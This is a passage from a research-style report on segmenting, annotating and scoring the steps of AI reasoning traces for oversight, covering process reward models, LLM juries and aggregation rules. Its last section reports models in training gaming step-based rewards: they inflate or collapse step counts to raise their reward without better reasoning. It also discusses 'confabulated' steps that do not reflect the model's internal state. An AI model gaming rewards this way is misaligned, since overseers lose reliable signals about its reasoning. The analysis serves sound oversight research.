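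The researchers tried two prompts on 200 units that they reviewed by hand. A short prompt with the list of episodes gave 83 per cent agreement, and a longer one with definitions and tie-breaks gave 90 per cent, a net gain of 14 units. Agreement on new traces may be lower because the researchers used these units to develop the prompt. Even so, the comparison shows that instructions can improve labels without changing the unit.

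The longer prompt handles "Plan during Verify" with one level of labels. A calculation that tests an earlier result counts as verifying, and other calculations generally count as implementing. Suppose the theatre trace had contained "4 times 36 is 144" in one sentence and "So 124 was wrong" in the next. The two-level scheme would label the calculation as an implementing sentence in a verifying paragraph, while Luo and colleagues' rule would label it as a verifying sentence. Both schemes are reasonable, but Luo and colleagues' rule will produce more verifying sentences for the same text, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

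### One label for a whole trace

At the other extreme, a coder can give the entire trace one label. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (October 2026) did this in a small side study in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* They asked models whether one statement followed from another, using cases where formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. Two annotators then classified the style of 34 traces from a Qwen model trained to reason and 34 from a version of the same model without that training. They labelled each trace as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed.

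Agreement between annotators was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. Most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". In one published example, the task was to decide whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". The trace contains an objection that burning plastic is unhealthy, then the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", and finally a rejection of the inference. One annotator labelled the trace "everyday" and the other labelled it "mixed". They may have noticed the same sentences and differed only over whether one remark about logic was enough to change the label.

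The annotators had also recorded whether each trace contained explicit signs of logic, everyday interpretation or uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues used these records to rebuild the labels by rule. A trace with only logical signs became formal, one with only everyday signs became everyday, and one with both became a conflict. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. The researchers conclude that the annotators mostly saw the same signs in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently, while the other model's traces were themselves ambiguous.

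This is plausible, but 34 traces are too few to measure kappa precisely, and the margin of error is probably more than 0.2 in either direction. The rule also changed both the categories and the way of choosing between them. The approach is still useful for large units. Coders can agree more easily on whether a long trace contains a remark about logic than on what kind of text it is overall, because they only have to search for the remark, without weighing every part of the trace against the rest.

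### A jury that reads everything and names single steps

*Reasoning Jury* combines the widest possible window with a small unit. Several models, called jurors, each read the problem, the full trace with numbered steps and the final answer. Each juror independently lists defects, and for each one it has to cite the steps involved, quote the text, explain what went wrong and rate the severity from neutral to fatal. The prompt also includes an instruction to mark any step that builds on an earlier error.

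Asking for a list reduces the computation that the wide window requires, because each juror reads the whole trace only once before making its list. In one set of traces that the jury examined, the average trace had about 13,000 tokens and 154 steps, so a judge that reread the whole trace for each step would have to process about two million tokens per trace.

When the system segments a trace itself, it cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps together most multi-line derivations, which cutting at every blank line would split. The accuracy tests, however, used steps that the benchmarks' human annotators had already marked, so the results do not show how well the cutting rule works.

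After the jurors read the trace independently, their findings go through one of two procedures. In consolidation, another model reads the trace and all the findings and writes a final list. In deliberation, the jurors argue over several turns under a moderator. The moderator sees only their discussion, not the trace, so that it doesn't become an extra juror with the power to decide who speaks.

The main test used Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The solutions average 9.3 steps, of which 3.9 are wrong. The score, balanced F1, combines the share of wrong steps that the judge finds, R, with the share of sound steps that it leaves unmarked, S:

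balanced F1 = 2RS / (R + S)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 out of 100 by itself, and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, scored 82.3 after deliberation, 13 points above the best single copy. On DeltaBench, which contains long traces from several fields, the jury scored only 61.5 and Opus scored 58.4.

Most of the gain came from pooling the jurors' findings. Marking every step that any juror had cited did nearly as well as deliberation, and better in two of six juries. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation because jurors rarely cited exactly the same steps.

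In the theatre trace, this can happen even when the jurors agree about the mistake. One juror might cite sentence 3, where the wrong product appears, another might cite sentence 5, where it becomes a wrong total, and another might cite sentence 6. No sentence gets two votes, so a majority vote would find no error. Jurors may also disagree because they find different mistakes. The step scores don't show which of these happened, and the remedies differ. Larger units or credit for near misses would help if jurors place the same mistake in different steps, but only more or better jurors will help if they overlook different mistakes.

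Evaluators must also choose whether to count flagged steps or defects. *Reasoning Jury* reports that a jury flagged 8,711 steps, or 2.9 per cent of the total, in 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super, another open model, on AIME problems. The jury found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. That makes about 3,400 defects, each involving two or three steps on average. Splitting the steps more finely would raise the number of flagged steps without adding any defects, and the paper acknowledges that its rates per step depend on the segmentation.

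A verdict on a step also leaves out information that the model could use. The jury found at least one real defect in each of 877 traces, 57.6 per cent of which still reached the right answer. When the model tried again knowing only which steps the jury had cited, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time, and this rose to 76.2 per cent when it also had the explanations and severity ratings. The comparison between the two kinds of feedback is sound, but the improvement over the original traces is harder to interpret because some failed attempts would have succeeded on a second try without feedback.

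### Whether an important-looking step affects the answer

The labels so far describe what a step does or whether it is right. An overseer may also want to know whether the model would have given a different answer without the step. A false step can be harmless, like sentence 3 of the theatre trace, which the model later corrects.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance much as Yue and colleagues measured a step's contribution, by having the model continue many times from the points before and after it. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer from s, the problem plus the trace so far. Let Q(s, a) be the same probability after the next step, a. The importance of the step is the difference, which researchers in reinforcement learning call its advantage:

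A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They estimated these probabilities by sampling 50 continuations at every step, with blank lines separating the steps. With 50 samples, the difference between two estimates can have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so they pooled estimates from neighbouring steps and looked for lasting changes. They counted a step as consequential if there was at least a 95 per cent probability that it changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

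Reading a step may not be enough to judge its importance. In one trace, a step mentioned a possible mistake in setting up the problem and a plan to check for it. A later step mentioned that point A might be in the wrong place. The two sound equally important, but the earlier step left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the later one raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

In traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with its thinking mode switched off, only 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential. Du and colleagues asked other models to judge from the text which steps these were. The score they used is close to 1 if a judge ranks the consequential steps above all the others, and about 0.02 if it ranks steps at random. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because the measurements are noisy. They estimated the highest achievable score at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 by using half of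 the continuations to predict labels from the other half.

The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Models trained for the task did much better on traces with wrong answers, scoring 0.28 to 0.30, but reached only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with right answers. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, so a judge can find it without understanding the reasoning. Reading the text helped little on traces with right answers, where the overseer wants to know which idea made the difference.

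A step with no measured importance may still be logically necessary. If the model would work out the same intermediate result in nearly every continuation, writing it down barely changes the probability of the final answer. The step with the highest measured importance may also differ from the one a reader would choose. Suppose that, from the end of sentence 6 in the theatre trace, the model reaches its final answer only 40 per cent of the time because it often fails to check its work. After sentence 7, "Wait, let me check the multiplication", the probability might jump to 95 per cent, since almost any check would reveal the slip. Sentence 7 then gets nearly all the measured importance, and sentence 8, which contains the correction, gets almost none.

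Unit size also affects which steps count as consequential. The probability after one step is the probability before the next, so the importance of a merged unit is the sum of the importance of its parts. Two neighbouring steps that each add 6 points are inconsequential on their own, but merged they add 12 and pass the threshold. If one step adds 30 points and the next removes 30, both are consequential, but the merged unit has an importance of zero. The figure of 1.8 per cent therefore applies to steps separated by blank lines, and it comes from small models. The researchers found even fewer consequential steps with thinking mode on, when a trace could run to more than a thousand steps.

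In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity partway through its calculation into probabilities for the next word. At the end of each step, they checked whether the correct answer already had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the written trace. The two checks gave the same result at 61.9 per cent of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks.

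The researchers then ran five overlapping tests for different kinds of mismatch. In 58.0 per cent of the cases these tests detected, the written trace continued but the internal probability barely moved. They call these "confabulated" steps. In a sample of 314 traces, the answer the model favoured internally never changed during such a step. The researchers had selected these steps for their lack of change, which makes this result less surprising.

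Their experiments on the text are stronger evidence. When they replaced these steps with other text, the accuracy of the final answers fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. When they cut traces short at a confabulated step, accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at a random step of the same trace. Part of that gain may come from where the cut falls, since a cut after the model has settled on an answer probably keeps more of the useful reasoning.

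Three language models that read only the text did not recognise these steps. In 82 per cent of the cases they inspected, they chose another category, for a model that settles on its answer before the trace states it. The two categories overlap, so this was often more a difference of emphasis than a mistake. But the three models agreed well with each other, at 0.78 on a chance-corrected scale, which shows again that judges can agree without matching a measurement of what happened inside the model.

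These percentages also depend on segmentation. If a model writes ten sentences after settling on an answer, they count as ten mismatches when each sentence is a step, but as one when the whole paragraph is a step. Li, Yang and colleagues split the text with a program that cuts at line breaks, transition words and ends of sentences, and its boundaries matched hand-marked ones with an F1 score of 0.87. They also tracked only the correct answer, so a model that had settled early on a wrong one would look undecided.

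### Codes as claims, and the case for consensus

In *Confusing claims for data*, Hammer and Berland object to the way research on learning often treats disagreement between judges as a nuisance to remove before the analysis begins. They argue that the transcript is the data, because anyone can go back to it, and that each code is a claim about the transcript. A table of codes therefore counts claims, and its numbers are uncertain in a way that the transcript is not.

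Coders have to use judgement, so they can get different results from the same records, whereas anyone averaging the same thermometer readings will get the same number. Coders usually report their agreement, settle the remaining differences by discussion and analyse the result as if it contained no errors. Hammer and Berland point out that 85 per cent agreement is a reason to doubt some of the agreed codes as well as the other 15 per cent, because coders who split on some close calls must have agreed on others by chance. They want researchers to publish borderline cases, explain how the coders settled them and discuss how much the totals could change.

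On the DeepSeek-R1 test sentences, the more accurate labeller gave the worse total for verifying. GPT-4.1 was right 80.5 per cent of the time, but so many of its mistakes were of the same kind that it labelled 28.4 per cent of the sentences as verifying, compared with 20.3 per cent in the human labels. A profile built from its labels would overstate the amount of checking by two-fifths. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on human labels, was right only 73 per cent of the time, but its mistakes largely cancelled out, and its total for verifying was within about one percentage point of the human figure. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would choose GPT-4.1, even if the aim was to measure how often DeepSeek-R1 checks its work.

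A disagreement can also show that the categories need to change. Leema Berland and Brian Reiser could not reliably separate evidence from inference in students' written arguments, so they began to code whether the student had kept the two distinct. That became one of the study's main findings. The annotators who could not agree between "formal" and "mixed" had a similar problem, and a report of only their final labels would have hidden it.

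Consensus labels are still useful for good reasons. Developers who train a PRM usually need one target for each step, and a benchmark needs an answer key. Some disagreements are also plain oversights, especially in mathematics. If one coder notices that 4 times 36 is not 124 and another does not, a short discussion should settle it, while averaging their labels would preserve the second coder's mistake. The success of *Reasoning Jury* suggests that several judges together can find many errors that each would miss alone.

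But a consensus label can make agreement look stronger than it was. In the jury's deliberation, a defect enters the final list if a majority of jurors endorse it, or if one juror raises it and nobody objects, although jurors may stay silent because they have not checked. The system keeps a confidence score and a record of dissenting views, but the benchmark score uses neither, so it treats a step that every juror condemned the same as one that a single juror mentioned. Developers who keep the judges' independent labels can train on the consensus and still measure how often, and on which steps, the judges first disagreed.

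## How step scores are combined into a verdict on the trace

Developers and overseers often need a single score for a whole trace so they can accept or reject it, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, or reward a model in training. An aggregation rule combines the step scores into that score. With most rules, the result depends on the number of steps as well as their quality, so dividing the same text into steps differently can change the verdict.

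### The theatre trace under seven rules

Suppose a judge scores each unit of the theatre trace by estimating the probability that the unit introduces no mistake. It gives 0.10 to the unit with the false product and 0.95 to every other unit, whether the units are paragraphs or sentences.

| Rule | Score for the trace | 4 paragraphs | 12 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Lowest step score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
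| Product | All step scores multiplied together | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Geometric mean | nth root of the product of n scores | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Mean | Sum divided by the number of steps | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Sum | All step scores added together | 2.95 | 10.55 |
| Last step | Score of the final step | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First error | Position of the first step below 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Splitting the trace into sentences adds eight sound units, which raise both means and more than triple the sum. They also lower the product, because each scores slightly below 1. Only the minimum and the last step's score stay the same, and they support opposite verdicts. The minimum remains at 0.10 even though the model corrects its slip in sentence 8, and the last step would score 0.95 whether or not the slip had happened.

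*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) defines a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculates it as the product of the step scores. In principle, this probability does not depend on how the solution is divided into steps. If each of three sentences has a 0.95 chance of being correct, given that the earlier ones are, the paragraph they form has a 0.95³, or about 0.86, chance of being correct. A judge with accurate probabilities would give the sound paragraphs about 0.86, and the two products would match. They differ in the table because the invented judge gives long and short units the same score. Real PRMs are also inaccurate, and the paper reports that its PRM was slightly biased toward rating steps as correct.

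### False alarms and missed errors in long traces

An overseer who wants to catch every mistake might reject a trace if the judge flags any unit. This is the same as taking the minimum and rejecting the trace if it falls below a threshold. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a sound unit with probability f, and its errors on different units are independent. It passes one sound unit with probability 1 − f and all n units with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability that it flags a sound trace is therefore

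P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 0.02, the judge flags 18 per cent of sound traces with 10 units and 87 per cent of those with 100. To flag only 5 per cent of sound traces with 100 units, f would have to be about 0.0005, or one false alarm in about 2,000 sound units. For traces of 469 steps, the average that Belkhiter and colleagues found for one model on AIME problems, f would have to be about 0.0001.

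A judge's errors on neighbouring units are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads a symbol, for example, may flag every line that uses the symbol. Suppose the 100 units fall into 20 groups of five and the judge always errs on a whole group or on none of it. There are then only 20 independent chances of a false alarm, and the rate for the trace falls from 87 to 33 per cent. If the judge errs on all 100 units or none, the rate is just f. Whatever the correlation, the rate can't exceed n × f, so an f of 0.0005 guarantees a rate of at most 5 per cent for 100 units.

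Correlation can also concentrate false alarms in certain traces. Suppose a judge has an f of 0.04 on traces in an unfamiliar style and 0 on the rest. If half the traces are in the unfamiliar style, the average f is still 0.02. With 100 units per trace, the judge flags about 98 per cent of sound traces in that style and none of the others, or about 49 per cent overall. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would not see that all the false alarms are in one style.

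The value of f may also change with the size of the unit. When f is small, the false-alarm rate for the trace depends mostly on n × f, so halving the unit size changes little if it also halves f. Fifty units with an f of 0.02 and 100 units with an f of 0.01 both produce a false alarm in about 63 per cent of sound traces. Finer units reduce false alarms only if f falls faster than n rises. If short fragments are harder to judge, f may even rise, so an overseer has to measure it at the unit size in use.

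A published error rate is hard to interpret without its unit. *VeryTrace* (2026), which checks reasoning by translating it into a formal language, reports that its verifier wrongly rejects 11.4 per cent of sound cases on ProcessBench. Error-free solutions in that benchmark average about seven steps. Suppose errors are independent across steps. If the 11.4 per cent is a rate per solution, the verifier wrongly rejects only about 1.7 per cent of sound steps. If it is a rate per step, the verifier rejects 57 per cent of sound seven-step solutions.

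The chance of missing errors can be calculated in a similar way. If the judge misses a bad unit with probability m, and misses are independent, it misses all k bad units in a trace with probability mᵏ. With m at 0.3, this probability is 30 per cent for one bad unit and less than 1 per cent for four. The labelling rule determines k. If only the step where a mistake arises is bad, the theatre trace has one bad unit at either size, so finer units give the judge no extra chance to catch it. If every step is bad until the model corrects the mistake, the trace has two bad paragraphs but four bad sentences. However, a judge who accepts that 4 times 36 is 124 will probably also accept the total of 844. When misses are this closely related, the chance of missing every bad unit stays near 30 per cent.

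False alarms also make a judge seem better at finding errors than it is. Suppose a trace of 100 units has one bad unit, and let f be 0.02 and m be 0.3. The judge flags the bad unit only 70 per cent of the time, but it flags at least one unit with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.98⁹⁹, or 96 per cent. It also flags 87 per cent of error-free traces of the same length. A flagged trace is therefore weak evidence of an error unless someone checks the unit that the judge flagged.

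### Products and the number of steps

The product of the step scores falls with every added step that scores below 1. If every step scores 0.99, the trace gets 0.90 with 10 steps and 0.37 with 100. A ten-step trace with one step at 0.40 and nine at 0.99 also gets 0.37, so a low product can come from one seriously doubtful step or from many slightly doubtful ones.

Lightman and colleagues noted in 2023 that the product creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps". They had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of problems when they used the product and 77.6 per cent when they used the minimum, a difference of three problems. The PRM also estimated how likely each step was to be neutral, and these figures count neutral as good. When the researchers counted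 neutral as bad, the minimum did better, with 77.8 per cent against 77.4. But all the solutions came from one model trained to write one step per line, so their lengths probably varied less than those of today's traces. The product and the geometric mean rank candidates identically if they all have the same number of steps.

*StrictPRMBench* (Pengfei Zheng, 2026) tested the effect of step count more directly by deleting steps. If the steps in a trace score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product of their scores is 0.45. Deleting the 0.7 step raises the product to 0.65, a 43 per cent increase, whether or not the argument needs that step. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. Deleting a step raises the geometric mean only if the step scored below that mean, and raises the minimum only if no other step scored as low.

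These calculations assume that the remaining scores stay the same, but a PRM may lower them because of the gap. Zheng therefore had seven scoring models rescore the shortened solutions. Each shortened copy replaced another candidate in a pool of 32 solutions, and the test measured how often the top choice changed. On average, the rate of change under the product was 9.6 percentage points higher than under the geometric mean, 10.1 points higher than under the minimum and 12.7 points higher than under the last step. A stricter comparison of the product and the geometric mean excluded cases where the replaced candidate had been the top choice. In the remaining cases, every change made the shortened copy the top choice.

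The effect varied a good deal between scoring models. For a recent Qwen PRM on competition problems, the choice changed in 17 of 302 cases under the product and 11 under the geometric mean, a difference that chance could explain. On 500 pools with no deletions, the two rules chose different solutions for 216 problems, but the product led to 372 right answers and the geometric mean to 369. Grading only final answers would therefore show almost no difference between the rules, even though an overseer would often read a different trace.

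Length can still affect the verdict after dividing by length. *CoLD* (2025) found that PRM scores themselves vary with step length, and uses an explicit length penalty as part of its correction. If longer steps score higher regardless of quality, merging steps also raises the geometric mean.

### Minimums, means and sums

If the scores are accurate, adding sound steps does not change the minimum score, because the worst step stays the same. But splitting a faulty step can lower the minimum. For example, a judge might give 0.4 to a half-right sentence and 0.05 to its false half alone.

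When scores are noisy, the minimum tends to fall as the number of sound steps grows, because a larger sample usually includes a more extreme low score. If scores for sound steps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest of 10 averages about 0.85 and the lowest of 100 about 0.82. This difference matters mainly when candidates have similar scores. Occasional gross misjudgements are a bigger problem. If a judge mistakenly assigns a score of 0.2 to 2 per cent of sound steps, a sound trace of 100 steps has an 87 per cent chance of a minimum of 0.2. It would then rank below a short trace containing a real mistake that the judge scored at 0.3.

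The mean, by contrast, rises when an evaluator splits only the correct steps. A trace with four correct steps out of five scores 0.80. If each correct step is split into three, 12 of 13 steps are correct and the score is 0.92. Splitting the wrong step into three wrong steps as well would bring the score back to 0.80, but if only one of those three parts contains the mistake, the score becomes 14 out of 15, or 0.93. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of structured mathematical reasoning, scores each trace by multiplying the share of steps that a PRM labels valid by ten. The same reasoning would therefore score 8.0 with the original five steps and 9.2 with 13. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, also use the share of correct steps as part of one training reward.

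In training, a model can produce the extra steps itself. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared the mean and the minimum step score as rewards for a model that answered medical questions. With the mean, the reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. With the minimum, accuracy improved and stayed above the starting point. The paper attributes this to good steps diluting bad ones in a mean, which lets the model raise its reward without fixing its weakest reasoning.

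*PRISM* (2026) limits this dilution by combining the share of correct steps with a verdict on the final answer. If the verifier marks the answer wrong, the trace scores below 0.3 whatever its share of correct steps, and if it marks the answer right, the trace scores at least 0.5. Splitting steps can change the order of traces within each group but cannot move a trace from one group to the other. The drawback is that a mistaken verdict on the answer overrides the verifier's findings on the steps.

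A sum is even more sensitive to the number of steps than a mean, because it increases with every positive score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that the range of a sum grows with the number of steps, while the range of a minimum does not. Even so, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) names the sum and the mean as the typical rules for scoring the work of agents, which are models that act through tools. In that paper, which deals with data analysis, a step consists of some reasoning, an action and its result. Tool calls set the step boundaries, so an evaluator has less freedom to move them, but an agent can still add steps by making more calls.

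### Matching the rule to what the scores mean

A rule for combining step scores that suits one PRM may be wrong for another, because PRMs estimate different things. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for whether a step is correct from labels for its value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. PRMs that follow *The Weakest Link Tells It All* estimate whether an error has occurred at any step so far.

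Multiplying the step scores makes sense when each score estimates whether an individual step is correct, but it counts the same doubt repeatedly when each score covers the whole trace so far. Suppose a PRM of the second kind scores the opening step 0.8 and detects no problems after it. Every later score is then also 0.8, and the last one is the PRM's estimate of the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. The product, however, is 0.33 if the trace is split into five steps and 0.04 if the same text is split into fifteen.

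Experiments only partly support this reasoning. *SPARE* (2025) found that the last step worked best for its own PRM, while the minimum and the product sometimes did worse than a model that scores only the whole solution. It links the conflicting results of earlier studies to differences in how researchers annotated the steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared several PRMs at choosing the best of eight solutions. On three Chinese mathematics benchmarks, the product beat the last step for Math-Shepherd's PRM, with an average accuracy of 80.4 per cent against 78.3, but did worse for a small Skywork PRM, with 79.4 per cent against 80.2. The Math-Shepherd result contradicts the argument about repeated doubts, which would have favoured the last step because Math-Shepherd's labels estimate the chance of eventual success.

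Other comparisons found small differences. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), using the last step's score and using the product of the step scores gave average accuracies within one percentage point of each other for each of three models whose solutions the PRM ranked. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum, but kept the minimum because one error can invalidate a proof. Taking the maximum did badly, as expected, since a single good step is enough for a high score. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that the share of correct steps and the position of the first error gave broadly similar results to the geometric mean.

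An evaluator can also use step scores to weight votes among solutions. In *SCAN* (2025), each solution's minimum step score is added to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the largest total is selected. This method selected the right answer more often than picking the single solution with the highest minimum. Agreement among solutions can make up for some noise in the scores, but the method selects an answer, so it is of little help in judging a single trace.

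All these tests count right answers. Different traces can reach the same answer, so the tests are good evidence about how to choose an answer but weaker evidence about how to judge reasoning.

### Scoring the position of the first error

Another approach is to find the first error in the reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a widely used test of this kind from 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. A judge must return the index of the earliest step with an error, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. They chose the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is debatable, as with sentences 4 to 6 of the theatre trace.

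The test score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. E is the share of erroneous solutions for which the judge gives exactly the right index, and C is the share of error-free solutions for which it returns −1:

F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

A judge that calls everything correct gets a C of 1 but an E of 0, so its F1 is 0. To test a PRM, researchers convert its scores into a step index. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses the first step where the estimated probability of valid reasoning falls below 0.5. A single false alarm before the real error therefore makes the answer wrong.

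Zheng, Zhang and colleagues found that blank lines divided some solutions into many incomplete fragments and others into a few long paragraphs. They removed all line breaks and had a language model insert new ones, so that each paragraph would be a logically complete step. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5 per cent of solutions. They discarded solutions whose final answer changed, but this check would not catch a change elsewhere, such as a silent correction of 124 to 144. Standardised steps make the benchmark fairer, but a PRM in ordinary use has to score the kind of uneven steps that they removed.

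Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts were unanimous on 96 per cent of the error-free solutions to school problems and 67 per cent of the erroneous ones. For the hardest problems, the figures were 80 and 48 per cent.

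Experts find it harder to agree on erroneous solutions because they have to choose the same step as well as notice that something is wrong. The published percentages leave out the discarded solutions. With those included, the first three experts agreed on roughly 46 per cent of solutions. The benchmark's answer key is probably more reliable than this figure suggests, because three experts agreed on every label, but it leaves out the hardest cases.

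The index also depends on the segmentation, even though the mistake stays in the same place in the text. In the theatre trace, the false product is in sentence 3, so its index is 2. If the units are t-units, sentences 1 and 3 each split in two, and the index becomes 4. If the units are paragraphs, it is 0.

Larger units also give more credit for near misses. Suppose a judge overlooks sentence 3 and points to sentence 5, where the model states the false total. This answer counts as wrong if the units are sentences or paragraphs, but as right if the evaluator divides the trace by the quantity sought, because sentences 1 to 5 then form one unit. An evaluator who wants to compare results across segmentations can ask the judge to quote the false statement, then check the quotation's position in the text.

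Splitting solutions into smaller steps can lower F1 even if the judge is just as accurate on each step. Suppose each solution has seven steps, and any error is in the third. The judge wrongly flags a good step with probability f = 0.02 and misses a bad one with probability 0.2. It passes an error-free solution with probability 0.98⁷, or 0.87. To locate an error, it must pass the first two steps and flag the third, which has probability 0.98² × 0.8, or 0.77. F1, the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, is 0.82. If each step is split into three and the error falls in the eighth of the 21 new steps, the accuracies drop to 0.65 and 0.69, and F1 drops to 0.67.

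Finer steps also move the expected position of the first error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if every step has the same probability p of containing an error, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. Counting from 1, the average position is 1/p, and the first step is always the most likely position. Many first errors in ProcessBench occur early, but this alone does not show that models reason worse at the start, because a late step can contain the first error only if every earlier step was sound.

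First-error scoring suits short written solutions better than long traces in which a model tries ideas and abandons them. The theatre trace counts as erroneous because of sentence 3, although the model fixes the mistake and gets the right answer. Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer to the hardest problems, 51.8 per cent contained an error. In a trace with hundreds of steps, some early slip is likely, and its position doesn't show whether the model later corrected it or relied on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a newer benchmark, UniversalBench, which includes long traces and requires a judgement of every step instead of only the first error.

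## How models in training exploit the way steps are counted

The rules in the previous section score text that already exists. When a developer uses the same score as a training reward, the model produces both the text and its step boundaries. Blank lines and the tags that open new steps are tokens like any other. If solutions with more blank lines earn higher rewards, training makes blank lines more likely, just as it makes right answers more likely.

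Most of the studies below train models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often 8 to 16. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the advantage depends only on differences in reward within the group, when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, a small difference in how the solutions are divided into steps can decide which of them training reinforces.

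Chi's talkative speakers gained credit by accident when sentences were counted. Training, by contrast, pushes a model toward whatever the count rewards, over hundreds of rounds of writing, scoring and adjusting. Most papers call each round a training step, but this report uses "round" to avoid confusion with the steps of a solution.

### Two opposite exploits in one study

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B without reference answers. They first taught it to put each step of a solution between tags. A second model, which they had trained as a judge, then gave a reason for each step and marked it correct or incorrect, before giving a verdict on the answer. The researchers compared four ways of turning these judgements into a reward.

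The simplest reward is the verdict y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second adds the share of correct steps, where the judge has marked k of the n steps as correct:

r = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Splitting sound steps raises k/n only if the judge has marked at least one step wrong. Suppose the model in the theatre example never checks its multiplication and answers 3,470 dollars in four tagged steps. The judge marks only the false product as wrong, so the reward is 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.30. If the model splits the three sound steps into nine, the reward for the same wrong answer rises to 0.4 × 9/10, or 0.36.

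GRPO enlarges that gain of 0.06, which is only a tenth of the 0.6 for a right answer. If all 16 solutions in a group fail, and eight of them are finely divided, the average reward is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.03. The finely divided solutions get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as eight right and eight wrong answers would get under a reward based on the verdict alone. On problems that the model cannot yet solve, splitting steps can therefore receive as much reinforcement as a right answer does elsewhere.

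This reward produced step inflation. The training reward and the average number of steps rose together, and the model's final accuracy was the lowest among the four schemes. In one published example, the task is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model solved it in 19 steps at round 80 and in 39 steps at round 270, with the right answer, 70, both times. The early solution converts the two numbers to base ten in steps 2 and 3, while the later one does so in steps 2 to 10.

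The later solution also contains a slip that the early one does not. Step 29 lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, and step 31 rules out the base that follows from it. If the judge noticed the slip, it would lower the score by 0.4/39, or about 0.010. A wrong step in the 19-step solution would lower it by twice as much. Inflating the step count reduces the penalty for each mistake, even when the answer is right.

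Another scheme, which Rahman and colleagues took from earlier work and call Global Step-Reward, had the opposite effect. It gives each step a mark c of +1 or −1 and divides it by the number of steps K in the solution:

r = c / K

The program then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. It gives each token the sum of the resulting values from that token's step to the end of the solution. These sums make up a fifth of the final advantage, and the verdict makes up the rest.

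Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps, K, stops a long solution from collecting more reward in total, but it also gives each of its steps less reward than the single step of an undivided solution. For example, if one faultless solution is tagged as a single step and another as ten, the single step earns 1 and each of the ten earns 0.1. The average over all eleven steps is 0.18, so the single step is far above average and each of the ten is below it. After dividing by the standard deviation, the tokens of the undivided solution get +3.2, while those in the first of the ten steps get −3.2. Because both solutions have the same verdict, this difference decides which one training reinforces.

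The model learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of tags, which is step reduction. The judge still tried to divide the text inside the tags, and usually marked the first part as correct. The opening of a solution often restates the problem, so it is unlikely to be wrong. In the theatre trace, the opening would be the 24 rows of 36 seats, which are correct even if later steps contain errors.

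The fourth scheme, Selective Advantage, has no step count in its formula. It computes an advantage from the verdict, then sets that advantage to zero for any step whose mark disagrees with it. The scheme therefore doesn't penalize correct steps in a failed solution or reward incorrect steps in a successful one. Step counts still rose throughout training. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge missed errors in very long solutions, so its marks no longer separated correct steps from incorrect ones.

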